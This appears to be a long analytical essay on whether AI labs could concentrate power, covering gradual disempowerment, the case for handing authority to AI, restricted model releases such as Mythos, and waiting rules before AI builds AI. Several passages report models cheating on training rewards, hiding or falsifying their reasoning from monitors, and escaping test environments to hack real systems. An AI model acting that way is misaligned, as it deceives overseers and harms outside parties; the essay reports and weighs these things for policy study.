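Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons institutions serve people. People have formal means of control, such as votes and purchases, and institutions depend on people's cooperation. Forethought's case about coups also starts from this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies and states, and to culture, which needs people to create and pass on its ideas.

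As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less. Formal controls may remain, but they weaken because people have less bargaining power and understand less of what the institution does. Competition speeds this up, since an organisation that keeps slow humans in its processes can lose to one that doesn't. The effects also spread from one area to another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, without any AI system trying to seize power.

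Unlike the leader in Forethought's scenarios, who sets out to stop depending on other people, everyone in Kulveit and colleagues' account may just be trying to do their job well.

A lab is a small version of such an institution. Its engineers have influence because the chief executive can't build anything without them. If models do most of the engineering, the engineers lose that influence, but the chief executive doesn't necessarily gain it. If the remaining staff can't run the company without the model, the chief executive is in a poor position to reject its recommendations, even though the chief executive and the board still have formal authority.

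Anthropic's own figures show the pressure to go further. Agents spend about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, so the same sessions would finish five times as fast if a lab cut out all the waiting and changed nothing else. Any competitive company would want to remove at least some of that waiting, even though it gives people a chance to say no.

*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known as "roon", who grants that handing things over is easy to oppose in principle. But roon writes that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up working to bring advanced AI about faster and giving more of themselves to it.

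One of several objections to this picture concerns speed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a Harvard lecture that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more unemployment by now, had they known what today's systems can do. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also conceded he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people. The job figures are good evidence against a rapid collapse of human influence, but weaker evidence about labs, which use agents much more extensively than the rest of the economy.

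Another objection is that organisations can't do without people as easily as the argument assumes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy, though they are writing about AI in general and not answering Kulveit and colleagues. Much of what an organisation does is settle disputes between people who want different things, and more intelligence doesn't settle what they should want. Still, people could remain necessary for this but have less say than before if a model prepared all the material for their meetings.

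A more hopeful reply is that people can use AI to supervise AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using AI for monitoring and control, and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz's account of Barak's post, Barak thinks labs would fail at this on their current path and would need to cap the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to do that. Better supervision would help against hidden aims, but it does less about the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise, because people would also accept the AI supervisors' reports for lack of time to check them.

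Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast for society as a whole, but it is easier to test inside a lab. A lab could record how often staff reject a model's recommendations on important matters, and how often the staff turn out to be right when they do. If rejections became rare but staff were still often right to reject, they would be deferring too much.

### The argument for handing over some authority

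Some people think it would be good to hand some authority to AI. Mills (2026) describes this as a common view inside Anthropic in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report of November 25. Her anonymous sources say that some employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Mills does not say how many employees hold this view.

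Supporters argue that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person can, people who insist on keeping control will cause avoidable deaths. They compare this with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all.

The comparison with self-driving cars works well for some decisions and badly for others. Nearly everyone agrees on what a good car journey is, crashes are easy to count, and the cars can drive millions of miles before anyone has to rely on them. One bad car can also be taken off the road without much harm. Designing a drug has some of these features, but choosing what values to train into the next model has almost none. People disagree about the goal, there is no agreed way to count failures, and a mistake may be hard to reverse. A model's record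 at writing software is therefore little reason to trust it with a decision about its successor.

Others see handover as the least bad outcome. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes someone at a large, unnamed lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. This person would have preferred a different outcome but considered this one better than everyone dying. Teslo also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and Teslo notes that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent.

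### What Amodei has said

Mills collected remarks in which Amodei seems to favour giving AI more authority. In February 2026 Amodei told the *New York Times*, speaking of "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. That month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values.

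He has also said, as Mills notes, that in "many cases" people will want to remain in control, even if that leads to worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had argued for human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied on the day the report came out, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Amodei wrote that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

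Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought labs might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and that some deployments might have to slow or stop so people could adapt to job losses.

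Most of his earlier remarks fit this distinction. A surgical system or a research project is a task, even if the AI gives some of the orders. The economy in his essay fits less easily, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented it as one possibility, not a plan. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

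People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He thought Axios's framing was uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already lets it make some decisions. Mowshowitz also reports that Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

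Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. Readers could also mistake a prediction for a wish. The *Washington Post*, in extracts that appear in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes a belief inside Anthropic that AI will inevitably supersede humans, but people can believe this and still dread it.

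### The critics and their interests

Ball calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and objects mainly to the resignation in it. He said at Harvard that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He said that he despised it, and that the industry lacked a positive vision of how institutions would work alongside AI. He published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

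On November 30, OpenAI took its own position in *People must remain in control of the future*, where chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

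They also answer Alexander's point about a fully aligned AI, arguing that even then, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The central disagreement is whether people have a right to make their own decisions, including poor ones. If only the quality of the decisions matters, an AI with the right values and better judgment should make them, but if people also have that right, good values are not enough. Amodei's reply puts him on the same side as OpenAI on this question.

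Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The position of Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI model development at Microsoft, is less clear. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* pairs the question in its title with a warning from him, but Constantin reports that Suleyman agreed when Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

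Ball, Altman, Brockman, Wang and Suleyman all work for companies that compete with Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading less than a week before the Axios report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei accusing his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Some AI leaders also had a political motive, since they feared that talk of giving up control was feeding a public backlash against the industry. Their arguments may still be right, but these motives are a reason to look at what their companies do. OpenAI still aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which is similar to the use of AI that Amodei says may need limits.

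Teslo and Lovely do not run labs, and their objections apply to every lab. Teslo asks what democracy would mean under an AI that directs society, and when most of humanity would get to consent to it. Lovely thinks the public should first decide whether anyone builds a technology meant to replace human labour, and he argues that labs ask people only how they would adjust it.

Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he doesn't think anyone has a workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligence at all, the other plans he has seen are, in his view, either worse or too unstable to last. OpenAI's proposal shows this instability, because a shared limit holds only while every leading lab keeps to it. The limit would also do little to stop a lab's staff from gradually coming to rely on a model well below it, which can happen if the model's advice is usually good and they have too little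 time to check it.

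## The view that the strongest models are safest in few hands

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes. Another way to reduce the danger is to restrict the most capable models to the lab that built them and perhaps a few vetted partners. Supporters worry mainly about what the public could do with such models. The restriction is an awkward remedy for anyone worried about the labs, because it creates the exclusive access that Forethought's coup scenarios depend on.

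### Why fewer users might be safer

Very few people want to shut down a hospital's computers or release a disease, and most of those who do lack the skill, which a capable model could supply. If one user in a million tried, a service with a billion users would have 1,000 people to stop, while a service with 10,000 users would probably never have any. Labs screen requests and answers for dangerous content with programs called classifiers, but someone who keeps rewording a request may eventually get past them.

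In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos had put the cybersecurity risk beyond doubt and that biological risks might soon follow. He compared frontier models to aircraft, and wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He added that the most powerful systems might before long look more like weapons-usable nuclear material. The aircraft comparison would allow public access to models that pass their tests, while the nuclear one would restrict access regardless of test results.

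Fewer actors should also be easier to oversee, because inspectors can watch three labs more closely than thousands of companies. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Outside evaluators could not work that closely with every company that uses AI. But unless a law requires access, the lab decides whether to grant it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time that Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

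The third argument is that a cautious lab with a lead can slow down without being overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a leading lab can influence its rivals to adopt better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

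Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also notes Amodei's admission that setting an example works, though less powerfully, for a lab that isn't in front, which weakens the case for leading. The recruitment tactic, for instance, requires only a company that talented people want to join.

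### The restricted release of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of restricted access. Anthropic said it restricted the model because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so it matters who gets the model first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes the project as a "head start" for defenders. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published such an account for a model it wasn't selling.

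9to5Mac (2026) reported that by June 2 Anthropic then planned to expand access to around 200 organisations in total, with partners in more than 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet its security requirements. A week later, Anthropic split access into two tiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while existing partners got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted, under an arrangement with the US government.

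Later in June, the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. After the government approved, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government now shared in a decision that Anthropic had made alone in April. Partners in other countries depended on both the company and the US government but had no vote in either.

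Restricting Mythos gave defenders about six months between the April announcement and the appearance of a comparable tool elsewhere. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that by holding back its models from February to June, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was useful if defenders spent it on repairs, but a lab that holds a model back can't make the delay much longer than its own lead.

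Anthropic's staff used Mythos throughout the months when the public could not, so Anthropic gave up sales but didn't have to slow its research. The steps Amodei announced on November 30 went further by also limiting internal use. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, and it delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

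### Doubts inside the labs

Six days before that announcement, Axios reported that the problem might be permanent. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills's sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

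The sources gave two technical reasons. First, labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, labs rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the monitors. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the labs have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

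Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates". That is a lot for a report of this kind, but some of them may not work at either lab, and she doesn't say how many employees share the view. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

The account is more believable because neither company disputed it in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back, even if doing so had drawbacks.

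Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the idea of keeping the best models inside the company. If the worry is that an outsider will ask a model for help making a weapon, keeping it inside the lab addresses that. But Mills's sources mostly describe models that cheat and conceal, which are at least as much of a problem for the people who work with them every day.

### Too dangerous to release, too dangerous to use

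Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, begins his essay *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2, 2026) with the labs' own reasons for holding a model back: a determined user might trick it into helping with a weapon, and the monitors might miss it.

Patel then compares releasing a model to the public with using it to build its successor. Agents doing that work could corrupt the next model's training data or leave gaps in the systems meant to contain it. He argues that a failure here would be worse than a failure with the public, because the next model will be able to do everything the current one can and more. A lab also needs monitors that catch misbehaviour before it trusts a model with such work. Patel likens keeping a model from the public but using it this way to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with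 the baby. He concludes that the problems a lab must solve for a public release are a subset of those it must solve for recursive self-improvement, so a lab that can't solve the first set shouldn't attempt the second.

The claim about subsets is only partly right. A model that did exactly what anyone told it to do would be dangerous to sell to the public but fairly safe with an engineer who has no wish to make a pathogen. A lab can consistently keep such a model in-house if it fears only what its customers would do with it, but not if it fears the model itself, as the employees in Mills's report seem to.

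Patel also expects labs to stop releasing their best models unless they are forced to. A public release slows a lab down because it requires work that doesn't help the lab's research, including classifiers, interfaces, legal review, agreements with cloud providers, and training the model in skills such as designing slides. Releases may also become less popular. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and a lab that keeps its model private avoids blame for the next round of lost jobs.

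The rewards of releasing a model are small compared with the prize for reaching superintelligence first. In the LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) highlights a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. That is at least a 4.5-fold rise relative to everyone else's use. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

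These are an investor's estimates, and they don't show that Anthropic could manage without customers, whose payments help buy the chips. Patel says only that it will eventually be able to. But the incentive he describes doesn't require bad faith. A lab could withhold one model after another for good safety reasons and still end up as the only user of the strongest AI in the world.

### Two waiting rules

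Both Amodei and Patel want a lab to wait before it uses a new model to build a better one. Amodei's proposed law would set a period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Patel would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days. Labs wouldn't have to release every model, and they could work on safeguards for as long as they liked before a release. The public version could also refuse to help with AI research.

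| | Amodei's waiting period | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| When the wait starts | When training ends | On public release |
| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | At least 90 days |
| Can a lab put a new model straight to work on its successor? | No | No |
| Can it do so later without ever releasing the model? | Yes | No |
| Can its leaders use an unreleased model for lobbying or strategy? | Yes | Yes |

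The dates for Mythos show how far apart the rules are. Staff first got the model on February 24, so Amodei's rule would have kept it out of capability research until some time between April 25 and May 25. Under Patel's rule, the wait would have run from June 9 to September 7 if Fable 5 counts as the public version, and longer if the withdrawal in June paused the count.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The exemption is sensible, but people could disagree about what it covers, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. For Mythos, the 14 days would have ended on March 10.

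The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between the offered 14-day wait and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

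Even that overstates the delay, because a lab keeps working during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The agreement between them is weak evidence because both use the same organisation's modelling, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. Still, both estimates are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has written could greatly reduce the risk.

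Amodei's rule would therefore slow a runaway loop somewhat and give testers time to find faults, but a lab could still keep its best model secret permanently. Patel's rule would prevent that, at least for any model the lab wanted to use in AI research. This is its great advantage for anyone worried about concentrated power, because governments, rivals and voters would see roughly what the lab had before the lab could build on it.

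Patel's rule has two weaknesses that his essay doesn't resolve. First, the public would get a model with safeguards, like Fable 5, while the lab used a version without them, like Mythos, so three months of public use without trouble would be poor evidence about the lab's version. AdamYedidia, who found the essay convincing overall, also doubts that a trouble-free release would show that a model was safe to use for building its successor. Second, if the waiting period starts only on release, a lab in a hurry to begin its next model has a new reason to cut short its work on safeguards.

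Neither rule would stop a chief executive from using an unreleased model for something other than research. In the invented case of Tern, both rules would have temporarily barred the new model from grading its successor, Patel's until 90 days after release. But Tern's policy staff could still have asked the new model to draft their comments on the bill, including page 31.

### Who gets to decide

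Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to labs choosing who gets access, which both rules still allow. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research they may do there.

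Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic backed down. Konwinski thinks the bad policy was the lesser problem: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." The episode is good evidence for his view, because a rule against helping competitors protects a company's business, and users could not tell it from a rule that protected the public.

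Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because fields such as aviation and medicine improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This argument works well for faults in a model, which more researchers would find sooner, but less well for misuse, because a thousand careful users don't make up for the harm done by one person who attacks a power grid.

He has a stake in the answer because he wants public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to state-of-the-art models for an open "research commons". He helped launch the effort at a meeting of people who work on open frontier AI. He doesn't call for unconditional openness, and he admits that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets. But a commons with access to the strongest models would need its own rules about who could join. It would move the decision about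 access to people with less commercial interest in it, which is an improvement, but they would still exclude some people.

### When internal models reach outside

CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. These incidents showed that a model kept inside a lab can affect more than the lab, contrary to an assumption behind the case for few hands.

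*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the incidents involving OpenAI. In June, one of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. Around midyear, OpenAI agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US capital markets. OpenAI admitted another intrusion on September 20, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

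Mills attributes the Hugging Face hack to unreleased models. Görgen does not specify which models were behind the other intrusions, so some may have involved models available outside OpenAI. But the Hugging Face hack is enough to refute the assumption, because nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

The incidents also count against the claim that a few labs are easy to oversee. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions into the US government sites, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent lab. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents that it published with its own reporting protocol. Görgen is a critic of self-regulation and chooses his examples accordingly, but the dates and omissions are damaging regardless of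 his views.

He also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face hack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. This is also a problem for Patel's rule, which would make the release date matter even more.

Wide release would still be risky, because an agent that can break into a government website by accident could do it on request, and a public release would give many more people the chance to ask. But the incidents undermine the idea that keeping a model in-house deals with the danger. A lab that restricts access protects outsiders from other users but leaves fewer people able to notice what its own agents are doing. Neither waiting period would have helped Hugging Face, because both would let a lab start testing a new model on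 the day it finished training. Amodei's separate proposal for a risk assessment before each internal deployment comes closer to addressing the problem.

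## The view that rivals and governments will keep labs in check

Outsiders discovered some of OpenAI's intrusions in the summer of 2026, and many people expect outsiders to continue keeping labs in check. In their view, several companies compete at the frontier, most organisations adopt AI slowly, and customers can switch to a competitor. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a few months behind the best closed ones. Governments also have courts, contracts and armies. If they are right, a lab would struggle to gain unchecked power even if its leaders wanted it.

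### A normal technology

The best-known basis for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that forecasts often merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because a crash can do serious harm. Organisations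 also rely on unwritten knowledge, so an AI system may have to learn the same job separately in each one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people can keep capable systems from getting too much of it. They don't want a person to approve every AI decision. They argue that either the person would approve decisions without really checking them or a less careful competitor would win.

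They have since given more weight to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI would gradually take over more of AI development, with no single moment of take-off. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it". In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will run regular tests to give early warning of it.

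They still think human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In their view, existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. That is true, but a more specific problem is that the limits on how fast AI is adopted are weakest inside the labs. A hospital has to buy a system, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator, whereas a lab's engineers can start using a new model as soon as their company lets them. They use it mostly to write code, and they can quickly see whether the code works. Slow adoption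 elsewhere protects jobs and institutions, but it also means that a regulator may still be negotiating its first AI contract when the lab it oversees already relies on AI agents.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument themselves, writing that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They had hackers and terrorists in mind, but a chief executive who used an internal model to break into military systems would be an attacker too. Slow adoption is better protection against the other military routes Forethought describes, in which an army has to buy AI-controlled weapons first.

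### Several labs at the front

Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, gives reasons why it might not happen. There may be a low limit on how good AI can get at persuasion or AI research. If AI progress stops reinforcing itself, companies that have fallen behind can catch up. Companies might come to rely less on expensive initial training and more on the computing a model uses while it answers, which could let more of them reach the frontier. AI could spread power by making it easier to gather citizens' preferences and hold votes on more questions.

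The race has been close so far. In *The Epoch Brief* for October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points. In the November 11 issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

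The competitors are still companies with a great many chips. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Cheaper training would help newcomers less than it seems if a model also needs a lot of computing to answer well.

Because customers can switch to a competitor, a lab that raised its prices or sold a visibly biased model would lose business, some of it to open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best of these scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. But the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable kinds of work possible and many people still pay for them.

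A customer that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider also faces large costs in moving to another, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out. The new provider may use the same cloud company or chip supplier as the old one. Marciniak worries most when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed.

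Competition is a good check on a lab that treats its customers badly, but a poor one on conduct that benefits the whole industry. Customers can punish a lab only for problems they notice in products they buy, and a model used only inside the lab has no outside customers. Rivals also have little reason to object to some abuses. In the Tern example, the change on page 31 exempted every lab's internal models from the law, so Tern's competitors would have gained from it too.

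### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model is a different kind of check, because no company can withdraw it once people have downloaded it. A legislature could run one on its own computers and get a second opinion that no lab controls. How useful that opinion is depends partly on how far the model trails the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the day a closed model first scored at least as high on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Fable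 5.2, had 368.

Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The other 29 days passed between that release and Raschka's calculation.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index and found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute cites its July estimate that the cybersecurity lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

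The measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they can see.

Estimates for the same models can also differ. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, so it had matched a closed model from mid-May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, concludes that open models didn't match GPT-4o until December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. A range of three to ten months, depending on the task, is a safer estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones than any single figure.

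With a lag of that size, a legislature still has a capable adviser. In the Apex scenario, the legislature could have used an open-weight model to test the forecast that blocking the merger would wreck the economy. Such a model would be less useful for finding a secret loyalty in a much stronger one.

Spreading capability also creates risks. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The check isn't guaranteed to last. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

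### The gap those figures miss

Raschka and Barry compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders have been able to test, so neither measures the gap between the labs' internal and public models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The dates for Mythos give some idea of how much this matters. Anthropic's staff had an early version 105 days before the public got Fable 5. Ergo then took another 175 days to reach Fable 5's score. Anyone who wanted an American model of that class to run on their own computers therefore waited 280 days longer than Anthropic's staff. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed the same score by November 4 at the latest, 253 days after the staff got their version. (That early version may have been weaker than Fable 5, in which case these figures overstate the lead.)

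The measured lag between open-weight and closed models could shrink while a lab's real lead grew. If every leading lab joined Anthropic's pause on general releases for a year, open-weight models would probably catch up with the best public closed model, and Raschka's measure would fall to zero. The labs' internal models might by then be several generations ahead of both.

There is already evidence that labs' internal models are well ahead of the ones they sell. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). An internal Claude model produced the proof. Alpöge guided the model's approach, but he says it far outpaced him near the end. A computer checked every step, and the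 community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the result the next day.

Mathematicians everywhere had access to the public models, and nobody had produced such a proof with them. But one result isn't enough to tell how many months ahead the internal model is. Some of the difference may come from Alpöge's skill, or from Anthropic's willingness to use more computing on the problem than a university could afford.

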